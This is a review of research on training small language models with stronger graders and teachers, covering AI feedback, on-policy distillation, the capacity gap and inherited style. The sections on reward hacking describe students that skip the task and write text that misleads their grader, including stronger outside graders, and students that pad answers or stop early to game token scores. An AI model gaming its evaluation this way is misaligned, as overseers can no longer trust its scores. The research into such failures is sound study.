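The same caution applies to the comparison between graders. With eight rollouts, the student graded by gpt-oss-120b had a win rate of 84.3%, and the student graded by a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had a win rate of 72.1%. On the standard tests, they scored 51.1% and 49.6%. The stronger grader probably produced the better student, but by a smaller margin than the win rates suggest.

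Tan and colleagues also trained the 1.4B model from scratch, with one rollout per context. The grader compared the rollout with a rewritten continuation, and the student trained on the one the grader preferred. This student won 32.4% of comparisons with the original Llama model, while a student trained from scratch in the ordinary way won 1.3%.

### Grading or imitation?

A stronger model can also write answers for the student to imitate. In 2023 and 2024, developers of many open chatbots used both methods, fine-tuning a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then training it on preferences from the more capable GPT-4. Sharma, Keh and colleagues argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) that using a weaker model for the answers than for the preferences made RLAIF look better than it was.

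"A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models" compares fine-tuning with training on AI feedback (RLAIF) for several open models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, using the same set of user prompts. GPT-4 or Claude supplied the preferences and also judged the finished models, which should have favoured RLAIF. Feedback typically raised the win rate by more than 10 points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers. But fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4 or Claude alone did as well or better. When the grader had also written the fine-tuning answers, its feedback added little or nothing. The gains had come largely from the grader being stronger than the model that wrote the fine-tuning data.

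Sharma and colleagues suggested that a weak student doesn't produce enough good answers for feedback to reinforce. They illustrated this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's answers were typically around the 80th percentile in quality and the student's around the 40th. In the simulation, preference training changed the probability of an answer a to

π(a) ∝ π_student(a) × exp(r(a)/β),

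where r is the learned reward and β, set to 0.1, limits how far the student moves. An answer with a reward 0.4 higher than a typical one becomes e⁴, or about 55, times more likely relative to it. If the student originally gave that answer once in 10,000 tries, it would still give it only about 0.5% of the time. Imitating the teacher's answers gave a higher average reward.

Another of their experiments suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Llama 7B had gained little from feedback, so they trained it on preferences between answers from Mistral 7B, a better model. Llama's win rate was 47.6%, compared with 45.0% when it trained on preferences between its own answers. Mistral reached 68.5% with Llama's answers and 71.1% with its own. The student's capability mattered more than which model's answers the grader compared.

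These experiments used a fixed set of preferences collected before DPO began, so the student couldn't build on its own progress. Later studies had students write new answers throughout training, and some found gains beyond imitation. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to write Chinese greetings, with an LLM grader that scored each greeting 0 or 1. Human experts rated the results:

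| Training | Excellent, common occasions | Excellent, other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Grader's rewards only | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then grader's rewards | 93.0% | 90.2% |

The grader was lenient, accepting 97.7% of the good greetings and about 27% of the bad ones in a test set labelled by how often people had clicked on and copied each greeting. Training may have worked anyway because the student wrote excellent greetings more than half the time from the start, so there were plenty of good answers to reinforce. This fits Sharma and colleagues' explanation, and a student that almost never succeeded might have gained less.

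Tan and colleagues compared imitation with training on grades in pretraining for safety, using fine-tuned versions of the same 8B model to rewrite text and to grade. Imitating the rewrites gave the student a quality win rate of 52.7% and a safety score of 86.5. Training it on graded comparisons between 16 rollouts and the original text gave 73.6% and 91.1. Grading helped even though the grader was no more capable than the rewriter. But they had trained the rewriter to leave safe text unchanged, so the student had less to imitate than it would have had with complete answers from GPT-4.

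### Reward hacking despite a large lead

Liu and colleagues tested whether training against a better grader produces better students or only higher scores. They used gpt-oss-120b as the standard, had it score a large set of answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these graders, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave a score directly. Others, mainly 4B and 8B models, reasoned first and were also trained on gpt-oss-120b's chains of thought. On existing answers, the two kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well. The 14B non-reasoning grader scored 87.8 and the 4B reasoning grader 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement.

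Three small students, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Those trained against non-reasoning graders eventually got nearly full marks from their own grader, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. A larger non-reasoning grader only delayed the fall. Students trained against reasoning graders ended with high scores from both their own grader and gpt-oss-120b.

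The high scores did not mean that the answers were good. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the Llama student trained against the 4B reasoning grader, and in every one the student had avoided the task and written text that misled the grader about the quality of the response. Scores from gpt-oss-120b had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, as one would expect if the students had discovered a trick.

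The outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-v2.0, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama student's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 92.4% for o3. The student scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, but another Llama student, trained against a pairwise reasoning grader, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. The Qwen students did much worse, so not every weak student learns such an effective exploit.

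A weak model can fool a much stronger one because it only has to produce an output that happens to exploit a weakness in the grader, even if it doesn't understand that weakness. Training then makes similar outputs more likely. By step 1,100, the Llama student had received more than a million scores. It trained against a small grader rather than gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4.1, so the experiment shows that an exploit can carry over to stronger graders, but not how quickly a student would find one by training against them directly.

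The exploit may have carried over to gpt-oss-120b because the small reasoning graders had learned gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its way of reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning graders without gpt-oss-120b's chains of thought, the 4B grader's agreement was almost as high, at 85.1, but the models trained against it fooled only that grader. Giving a non-reasoning grader rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised its agreement to 89.7 but did not prevent reward hacking. A developer who uses a stronger model to check for reward hacking may therefore miss it if the training grader learned from that model.

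The grading prompt already contained rules against manipulation, and the researchers revised it several times to target this exploit, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. Both large graders date from 2025, and newer models may recognise this exploit, though a student trained against them could find others. One proposed defence is debate, in which models argue about an answer before the grader decides.

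## Distilling from a teacher that is far ahead of the student

When every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, right-or-wrong verdicts give the student no signal, but a teacher can still score each token of those answers. This is a reason to use distillation when the teacher is far ahead of the student. However, a stronger teacher sometimes produces a worse student than a weaker teacher does, and researchers disagree about how much the capacity gap between teacher and student matters.

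### Teacher texts and token scores

The simplest form of distillation is to fine-tune the student on texts the teacher has written. The teacher writes out its reasoning and an answer for each prompt, and the developer usually discards the texts with wrong answers. Training then raises the probability the student gives to each token of the remaining texts. The drawback is that the student only practises continuing the teacher's sentences. When it later makes a mistake in its own writing, it has to continue from a point unlike any in its training texts.

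In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher scores. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, give the quantity that training minimizes as

L = E[ Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) × log(pₜ(v)/qₜ(v)) ],

where E is the average over answers written by the student, and pₜ(v) and qₜ(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v at position t. The inner sum is the reverse KL divergence at one position. Most developers save memory by estimating it from the score of the one token that the student actually wrote, log q − log p.

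Suppose the student has written "5 + 2 × 3 =" and the next token can be either "5", which begins the correct step, 5 + 6, or "7", which begins the wrong one, 7 × 3. The student gives "5" a probability of 40% and "7" a probability of 60%, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. If the student writes "7", the token's score is ln(0.1/0.6), or about −1.79. If it writes "5", the score is ln(0.9/0.4), or about +0.81. The average score is 0.6 × (−1.79) + 0.4 × 0.81, or about −0.75, so the divergence at this position is about 0.75.

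A much weaker student might give "5" a probability of only 0.1%. The score for "5" would then be ln(0.9/0.001), or +6.8, but the student would write it only once in a thousand answers. On average, training pushes the model towards a token in proportion to the token's probability times how far its score exceeds the average score. For the first student, that is 0.4 × (0.81 + 0.75), or 0.62. For the weaker one, it is 0.001 × (6.80 + 2.29), or 0.009, so the student that needs the correction more gets a much weaker push towards it.

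Fine-tuning on the teacher's texts doesn't have this problem. The average push there is the teacher's probability minus the student's, which is 0.5 for the first student and 0.9 for the weaker one.

On-policy distillation can work much better when the teacher and student are closer in capability. In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-1.7B initially solved 14.7% of the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 23.3% after fine-tuning on fixed solutions and 32.6% after on-policy distillation from Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

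### How large should the teacher be?

Researchers first noticed the capacity gap in image models. Jang Hyun Cho and Bharath Hariharan reported in 2019 that distillation could harm a student whose teacher was far more capable. In 2020, Seyed Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed distilling the large teacher into a medium-sized "teacher assistant," then distilling the assistant into the student.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, looked for a rule for choosing the best teacher size. They took GPT-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights and made students of various sizes by pruning them (removing the least important weights). Each student then learned partly from its teacher's probabilities and partly from real text. For a given student size, larger teachers gave better results up to a point, then worse ones.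 The best teacher was consistently about 2.5 times the size of the student.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on larger models by making 3B students from four Llama models. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test where guessing gives about 25%.

| Teacher | Teacher, GSM8K | Student, GSM8K | Student, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
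| Llama 2 7B | 14.1% | 8.1% | 28.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.1% | 5.3% | 26.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.4% | 3.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8% | 10.4% | 31.7% |

The rule predicts that the best teacher has about 7.5B parameters, and the 7B model was the best of the three Llama 2 teachers. But Llama 3.1 8B is almost as good at GSM8K as Llama 2 70B, and it produced the best student overall. So the 70B model's large lead in ability did not hold back its student. Pruning is a more likely cause, because a 3B student keeps about 43% of a 7B teacher's weights but only 4% of a 70B teacher's.

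Zhang and colleagues also tried a 5B teacher assistant between the 7B teacher and the 3B student. The student did slightly worse on all six of their benchmarks. They didn't try an assistant with the 70B teacher, where the gap between teacher and student is much larger.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, avoided pruning and trained students from scratch to match a teacher's probabilities on web text. Their models had 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. They measured each model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token, and fitted a formula of the form

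L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher, N is the student's size, and D is the amount of text it trains on. A, B and the exponents are fitted constants. The second term is the student's error in imitating the teacher, and the factor g grows as the teacher improves. A better teacher therefore gives the student a target that is better but harder to imitate. Improving the teacher stops helping when a small reduction in L_T increases the imitation error by more than that reduction.

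Where this happens depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student would reach by training on the same amount of text without a teacher. Larger students, and students with more training text, can benefit from better teachers. The teacher's size matters only through its loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time can be as good as a large one trained briefly. Busbridge and colleagues show that the linear rule is a special case, for teachers with the most efficient ratio of size to training data.

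They also found that, with enough text, ordinary pretraining always caught up with distillation or overtook it. If a developer has to train a teacher first and will use it for only one student, ordinary pretraining is a better use of the computing power. These results are about predicting web text and don't show how large the teacher's lead should be when a finished model learns to reason.

### When a higher-scoring teacher fails

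Li and colleagues studied on-policy distillation of mathematical reasoning. They began with a 1.7B student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base ("Base" means it has only been pretrained), and two 4B teachers with similar scores on competition problems. One teacher was Qwen3-4B, a finished chat model, used without its long chains of thought. They made the other by training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO. The student did consistently better with the GRPO teacher, even though that teacher scored no higher.

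They attribute this to how similarly the student and teacher reason. To measure similarity, they listed each model's 16 most probable next tokens at every position in the student's answers. The overlap is the share of tokens on both lists, so 12 shared tokens would give 75%. Overlap was higher at the start with the GRPO teacher, which had also begun as a base model. Overlap with the chat model caught up during training, but the student's accuracy didn't.

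But similarity alone was not enough. The next student was R1-Distill-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. Distilling from R1-Distill-7B, a larger model with the same training, did not improve the student. Distilling from JustRL-1.5B, a copy of the student with additional reinforcement learning, closed more than 80% of the gap between the student's score and the teacher's, even though JustRL-1.5B scored slightly lower than R1-Distill-7B.

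Overlap rose steadily from about 72% to 91% in the successful run and stayed flat in the failed one. The shared tokens carried 97% to 99% of both models' probability, so the models were converging on the tokens they were likely to write. Training on the shared tokens alone worked almost as well as training on all 16 of the student's tokens, and much better than training only on tokens outside the overlap.

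The same student gained much more from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which is R1-Distill-7B with additional reinforcement learning, than from R1-Distill-7B itself. The same pattern appeared with a Qwen3 student and two 4B teachers. Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher needs abilities beyond those the student's own training has already covered, and a compatible way of reasoning.

They then reversed the roles, making JustRL-1.5B the student and R1-Distill-1.5B, the model it came from, the teacher. JustRL lost almost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning, which is unsurprising because the training rewarded agreement with a weaker model. But JustRL fell to about the same level, along almost the same path, when the teacher was R1-Distill-7B, which scored slightly higher than JustRL had before distillation.

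The likely reason is that the two R1-Distill models give nearly identical token probabilities on text written by JustRL. The 7B model's benchmark score depends on the text it writes itself, but its token scores depend on how it would continue the student's text.

Li and colleagues tested two ways to bring student and teacher closer together. The first was a warm-up. Before on-policy distillation began, Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on 200,000 answers written by its teacher, Qwen3-4B, the less successful chat model from the first experiment. Overlap was much higher from the start, and the student stayed ahead of one without the warm-up until the end of training. The two-token example would predict this, because training on texts can make a teacher's token probable enough for the student to start writing it. But the warmed-up student also had far more training in total, so some of its advantage may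 come from the additional data.

The second remedy was to choose prompts like those in the teacher's own training. Changing only the instructions around each problem to match the wording used to train JustRL improved results on all three tests. Using the same problems that the teacher had trained on also helped, but it made the student much more certain of its next token and so less likely to try other approaches. Li and colleagues therefore suggest mixing in other problems.

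Long answers also cause difficulty, because as an answer goes on, the teacher has to score text that it would be less and less likely to write itself. In one test, the teacher took over long student answers partway through. Taking over after 1,000 tokens raised accuracy by 37 points, but taking over after 16,000 tokens raised it by only 2. When Li and colleagues allowed answers of 10,000 tokens or more in training, the runs became unstable, starting at the end of the answers and spreading backwards.

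A simple remedy is to score only the beginning of each answer. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, trained R1-Distill-1.5B with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher and stopped each answer at a quarter of the maximum length. The student averaged 55.0% on three competitions after 10.2 hours of training, while training on full answers took 29.7 hours to reach 54.8%. Stopping at a tenth of the length gave 53.3% after 5.3 hours. The teachers in that study were the same size as their students, so the results may not hold when the capacity gap is large.

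### Scores that track correctness but give little direction

R1-Distill-7B failed as a teacher even though its scores distinguished correct answers from wrong ones at least as well as JustRL-1.5B's did. Li and colleagues averaged the token scores in each of the student's answers. If one correct and one wrong answer are picked at random, the correct one has the higher average about 75% of the time with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, and 73% of the time with JustRL-1.5B.

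But on-policy distillation uses each token's score to change the student's weights, rather than using these averages to rank answers, and the changes can cancel out. If one token pushes a weight up by 3 and another pushes it down by 3, the weight doesn't change, while two pushes of 1 in the same direction move it by 2. R1-Distill-7B's token scores were larger than JustRL's later in training, yet they produced smaller updates. Li and colleagues suggest cancellation as the reason but haven't tested it.

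The averages may also be weaker evidence of correctness than they seem. Correct answers come more often from easy problems, where the student and the teacher probably agree more. Agreement raises the average score, so a teacher could appear to recognise correct answers without giving the student useful advice on a hard problem.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, use a similar comparison to predict whether a teacher will help. They call it informativeness:

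I = mean token score in correct answers − mean token score in wrong answers.

If correct answers average −0.10 and wrong ones −0.25, I is +0.15. When I is negative, the teacher's scores favour the student's wrong answers.

The experiment compared four teachers for Qwen3-1.7B-Base: the finished chat models Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and a version of each with additional GRPO training. The strongest teacher, Qwen3-4B-GRPO, had negative informativeness throughout. Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO started below zero, later rose above it, and produced the best student. The two chat models stayed near zero, and their students improved quickly at first but soon levelled off.

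The paper is inconsistent about how badly the student did with the strongest teacher. The text reports its accuracy on AIME 2025 as around 2% throughout training, but the table of final results lists 13.5% for the same combination. According to the table, the capacity gap had a small effect. Across seven tests, the student averaged 28.1% with Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO as its teacher and 26.7% with Qwen3-4B-GRPO, both higher than the 22.4% from GRPO without a teacher.

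The ranking of the teachers also changed with a better student. When the student was the chat model Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B-GRPO was the better teacher by an average of one point across four competitions. This fits the idea that a more capable student can learn from a more capable teacher, but a one-point difference is weak evidence.

Informativeness alone doesn't reliably predict whether a teacher will improve its student. R1-Distill-7B scored correct answers higher than wrong ones but failed to improve its student, while the two chat models had informativeness near zero and produced rapid early gains. A negative value is still a useful warning.

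Wang and colleagues also found that students could exploit the way token scores are averaged. Suppose a wrong answer has 500 tokens whose scores total −100, an average of −0.2. If the student adds 4,500 filler tokens that each score zero, the average rises to −0.02 even though the answer is still wrong. In other runs, the student stopped after writing a safe opening sentence that the teacher scored highly. Both are reward hacking, although no grader gave a verdict on the answers.

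One remedy is to limit the influence of any single token. Wang and colleagues either clipped scores at fixed limits or replaced each score s with sign(s) × log(1 + |s|), which turns −8 into about −2.2 but leaves −0.1 almost unchanged. With Qwen3-4B-GRPO as the teacher, clipping raised the student's average from 26.7% to 28.1%, while the logarithm hardly helped. With Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO, the logarithm worked better, raising the average from 28.1% to 30.4%. The researchers suggest that a much stronger teacher's extreme scores are noisier, and that clipping removes more of this noise than the logarithm does.

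### Weighting advice by its usefulness

A student can get worse by imitating a teacher's solutions if it can't reliably complete them. Suppose a problem has an elegant solution and a laborious one. The teacher succeeds with the elegant one 90% of the time, but the student would succeed with it only 10% of the time and with the laborious one 40% of the time. Imitating the teacher steers the student towards the elegant solution, which lowers the student's accuracy at least until it has learned the rest of that solution's steps.

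Sabbaghi and colleagues looked for such cases in 512 answers by Qwen3-1.7B. In each answer, they found the position where the student and the teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, disagreed most, replaced the student's token with the teacher's most probable one, and let the student finish. The change turned a wrong answer into a right one 9.6% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.8% of the time. Some of these reversals probably come from rewriting the rest of the answer rather than from the replaced token. Still, using the teacher's token at the point of greatest disagreement produced no net improvement.

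Their remedy is to weight the teacher's advice by its advantage for the student. After the text h written so far, the advantage of a token a is

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h),

where Q is the student's chance of success if it writes a and then continues on its own, and V is its chance if it chooses the next token itself. If the student would normally succeed 30% of the time, but only 20% of the time after the teacher's preferred token, the advantage is −0.1. Training then makes that token less likely, even though the teacher recommends it.

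Measuring this directly would mean finishing the answer many times for every candidate token. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead estimate it from the answers the student has already written and whether each was correct. With this weighting, Qwen3-1.7B solved 35.0% of AIME 2024, compared with 32.6% for the best ordinary distillation. On held-out problems like those in training, it solved 78.4%, compared with 73.2%. In coding, the weighted method did better on one benchmark and slightly worse on another.

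They also prove that a sufficiently small training step with these weights can't lower the student's expected success, whereas a small step towards a better teacher can. The proof assumes exact updates, which real training only approximates. The method needs reliable verdicts on the student's answers. On tasks without an answer key or a test program, those verdicts would have to come from a grader, whose mistakes would affect which advice the student follows.

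### Help on problems that the teacher can't solve

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, found no clear difference between training a student on problems its teacher could solve and training it on problems its teacher couldn't. If a teacher helps by supplying solutions, it should be most useful on the problems it can solve. They paired each of two students with two teachers and collected 7,000 problems that both teachers had solved and 7,000 that both had failed. The table shows each student's average accuracy on six mathematics competitions before and after training on one of these sets.

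| Student | Teacher | Before | After training on failed problems | After training on solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 25.5% | 31.6% | 29.9% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | 13.0% | 26.7% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 14.2% | 13.2% |

The two successful teachers helped just as much on problems they had failed, while the other two barely helped even on problems they had solved. Each teacher attempted each problem only once, so it could probably have solved some of the problems it failed. But if students mainly learned correct solutions from their teachers, the solved problems should still have given much better results.

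Yang and colleagues argue that the student learns a general way of reasoning, including when to keep several options open. They measured this with entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one next token and higher when it spreads that probability over several. In successful runs, the student's entropy began to rise and fall at the same points as the teacher's.

To test whether this caused the improvement, they built an artificial teacher from R1-Distill-1.5B itself. They kept the student's ranking of tokens but spread out or concentrated its probabilities at each position to match the entropy of JustRL-1.5B. The student gained 2.2 points in 100 steps with this teacher, compared with 4.8 with JustRL-1.5B. A student can't learn from an exact copy of itself, so nearly half of the gain with JustRL-1.5B could come from learning where to be uncertain, without any change in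 how the teacher ranks tokens.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that on-policy distillation teaches few new solutions. They let students try each problem up to 1,024 times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The distilled student had a clear lead when given only a few attempts, but the untrained student nearly caught up when given many. The untrained student could already find most of the solutions occasionally, and distillation made it find them more often.

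The entropy pattern may also help developers choose a teacher. Across ten student-teacher pairs, the less closely a student's entropy matched the teacher's before training, the more the student gained (rank correlation 0.98). The gain had a correlation of −0.01 with the teacher's benchmark score and −0.61 with the teacher's size. For R1-Distill-1.5B, the best of five teachers was Nemotron-1.5B, a model of the same size, which added 11.0 points, while R1-Distill-7B added 0.2.

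This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that a student learns more from a teacher that resembles it. Both could be true if a student has little to learn from a teacher that is too similar and can't follow one that is too different. Most of the teachers that Yang and colleagues tested were closely related to their students, so they were more likely to be too similar than too different. With only ten pairs and two students, the correlation is also very uncertain.

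### Does the capacity gap matter in practice?

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, question how much weight developers should give to the capacity gap when they train students on a teacher's texts. They started with the data and code from *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), which had reported that small students did worse with texts from large teachers or with long chains of thought. That study compared students only after distillation. When Kajitsuka and colleagues added scores from before distillation, they found that distillation had made most students worse, whichever teacher they had, so the original comparison had mostly measured which teacher did less damage.

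The earlier study also kept only the problems that both teachers solved. This makes the comparison of their texts fairer, but it removes one practical benefit of a stronger teacher, correct solutions to more problems.

Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore ran a new comparison on tasks where distillation had a better chance of helping. They chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, on which teachers beat students by more than 30 points on average. Each student trained on all the correct texts from its teacher. They looked for evidence of a capacity gap in tasks where the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher but larger students did not.

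Distillation from Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-72B reliably helped on 11 tasks, and 8 of them showed this pattern, which doesn't suggest that the capacity gap is rare. When the teachers were two 32B models, one that wrote short reasoning and one that wrote long reasoning, only 2 of 10 tasks showed the pattern. Most results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, so a difference of several points could be chance.

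The practical case for a strong teacher rests mainly on two tasks, checking nested brackets and sorting words, where one teacher was far better than the other. On these tasks, the better teacher's students did at least as well as the weaker teacher's. The better teacher's main advantage was that it supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct texts. When the researchers used only problems that both teachers had solved, most of the advantage disappeared. They advise first checking that distillation improves the student at all, then choosing the stronger teacher if the difference between teachers is large.

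The missing baseline explains much of the disagreement about training on mathematical texts, but it can't explain the failures in on-policy distillation. Li et al., Wang et al. and Yang et al. all reported the student's performance before training. Against that baseline, R1-Distill-7B brought no meaningful improvement to R1-Distill-1.5B in two studies, and it made JustRL-1.5B worse. Qwen3-4B-GRPO did improve its student, from 4.5% to 26.7%. It failed only by comparison with a smaller teacher, whose student scored 1.4 points higher.

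The clearest on-policy failures are also poor evidence that a large lead is harmful. R1-Distill-7B failed as a teacher and JustRL-1.5B succeeded, although R1-Distill-7B was only slightly ahead on benchmarks. The difference was JustRL's additional training. A developer choosing between teachers would learn more from a short trial run with each, comparing the trained student with the untrained one, than from the teachers' benchmark results.

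None of these experiments tests a gap as large as the one between a frontier model and a small student. The teachers in the on-policy experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, except for a 32-billion-parameter teacher in Wang and colleagues' test of repeated attempts.

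## How the grader's visible style reaches the student

A student that learns from a far more capable model can pick up its style as well as its ability. The student may train on text the stronger model wrote, or the stronger model may only rank the student's answers, in which case its preferences determine which of the student's habits become more common. Style can also affect scoring after training, when a grader related to the student's teacher may raise the student's score because their styles are similar, without changing the student itself.

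Models differ visibly in style. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words from GPT-4.1, 9.09 from Claude Opus 4.6, 6.95 from DeepSeek V3 and none from Meta's Llama models. A student's training text would therefore contain an em dash about every 94 words if GPT-4.1 wrote it. The paper attributes the habit to formatted training text and to human raters who reward it, but the counts alone can't establish the cause.

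### Training on the stronger model's texts

The best-known evidence dates from 2023, when many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters this way. The students looked impressive at first. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts and rated roughly 70% of the imitation model's answers as at least equal to ChatGPT's. Grading with GPT-4 showed the same trends.

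Much of this success came from style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time. That rose to 50% after training on 20 million tokens of ChatGPT's text, and to 81% after 150 million. ChatGPT itself used a list again only 83% of the time when it answered the same prompt twice. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13B student's accuracy fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. In one example, the student explained a reinforcement learning method using the same structure as ChatGPT, with an opening paragraph, a list and a closing summary, but got the content completely wrong.

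The result applies to early models that broadly imitated a chatbot. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the 13B model on about 6,000 ChatGPT examples that resembled Natural Questions, its accuracy rose to 27%. Later students have also learned to reason better from their teachers' texts. But the experiment showed that style can transfer almost completely while knowledge doesn't, and that both people and graders may mistake style for knowledge.

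A grader can also influence style through texts the student never sees. If the grader writes the reference answer and then scores other answers by how well they match it, an answer laid out like the reference may score higher than an equally good one with a different layout. A rubric can reward a habit directly, for example with a point for summarizing the answer at the end. These effects are plausible, but experiments on training texts don't measure them.

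### Identifying the teacher from the student's grammar

If students copy their teachers' style, it should be possible to identify a student's teacher from the student's texts. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained copies of GPT-2 on texts from five teachers: two Llama 3 models, two models from Mistral, and Gemma 2 9B. The students learned to summarize, answer questions or follow instructions. The researchers then tried to identify each student's teacher from its texts. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

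The obvious methods of matching a student to its teacher failed. Comparing their wording worked hardly better than chance. The researchers also expected each student's texts to be easy for its own teacher to predict, but the summaries by Gemma's student were unusually hard for Gemma to predict.

Grammatical patterns worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old bridge collapsed" and "a careful reader noticed" both became determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They trained a simple classifier on the 50 most common four-word patterns in the teachers' texts and applied it to the students' texts. It identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time across seven datasets, compared with 44% to 68% for a classifier that used sequences of one to four actual words. The grammatical patterns did better on six datasets and slightly worse on the seventh,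 which tested instruction following. (The paper's text and table give different figures but the same ranking.) This is probably because word choice depends more on the topic than sentence structure does.

Few developers release a student straight after fine-tuning, and later training might erase the teacher's style. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 public models descended from R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-7B, two students of DeepSeek's R1. Other groups had trained these students further, mostly with reinforcement learning and no new texts from R1.

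Jang and colleagues' method also counts grammatical patterns, but it ignores those that all the candidate teachers use about equally often. It then checks whether a student is closer to one candidate than the other candidates typically are to it. With ten candidates, it picked R1 for all 12 models, on both mathematical and conversational prompts. The older classifier picked R1 for nine of the models on mathematical prompts but for only one on conversational prompts. The teacher's style had appeared during fine-tuning and survived the later training.

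This kind of evidence has limits. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) points out that many current models may already have learned from one another, so a student may have no single true teacher. Jang and colleagues' method was much less accurate when the candidates included close relatives of the teacher. They also found that further fine-tuning can hide an earlier teacher, so a negative result does not prove that a developer never used a model's texts.

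### How rankings turn a preference into a habit

A grader can change a student's style without writing a word. Suppose a student uses lists in 20% of its answers, and the lists make the answers neither better nor worse. When only one of two answers has a list, the grader picks that answer 60% of the time. The student writes two answers to each prompt and trains on the one the grader prefers. If p is the share of answers with lists and w is the grader's preference for them, the share among the preferred answers is

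p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)w.

Both answers have lists in 4% of pairs, and exactly one does in 32%. The grader picks the list in 60% of those mixed pairs, or 19.2% of all pairs, so 23.2% of the preferred answers have lists. If the student learns to use lists that often and the process repeats, the share reaches 39% after five rounds and 64% after ten. Real training algorithms don't follow this calculation exactly, but they also make preferred answers more likely and then sample new answers from the updated student.

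Rankings can only strengthen a habit that the student already shows occasionally, whereas training texts can introduce a new one. Rankings may influence weak students especially easily. When all of a student's answers to a prompt are poor, they may differ mainly in style, and GRPO's rescaling can turn the grader's tiny preference for one style into a large advantage.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured such preferences. For each of several formats, they made 200 pairs of answers, one with the format and a copy without it. An unbiased grader would prefer each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with a list 76% of the time, with emojis 87%, and with bold text 90%. In larger existing preference datasets, people also tended to favour bold text and lists, but usually less strongly than GPT-4 did, and they did not share its preference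 for emojis.

A reward model can learn a preference like this from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues trained one on data without lists, and it preferred the answer with a list in 51% of test pairs. When they added training pairs in which the answer with a list always won, that rose to 71.5% with those pairs at 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% at 0.7%.

They then used a reward model biased towards lists and bold text to train two versions of a student. The first wrote all its answers to 60,000 prompts before training began. The second trained in three rounds, writing new answers to a different set of 20,000 prompts in each. After one round, the second version was about as biased as the first was after all 60,000 prompts, and further rounds made it more biased. This fits the calculation above, in which each round gives the grader more lists to choose.

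Deleting every formatted answer from the reward model's training data removed 57% of the pairs and made the model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues had more success training the model to score quality and format separately, with a penalty when the quality score correlated with the amount of formatting. The model's preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 54%, with no overall loss of accuracy.

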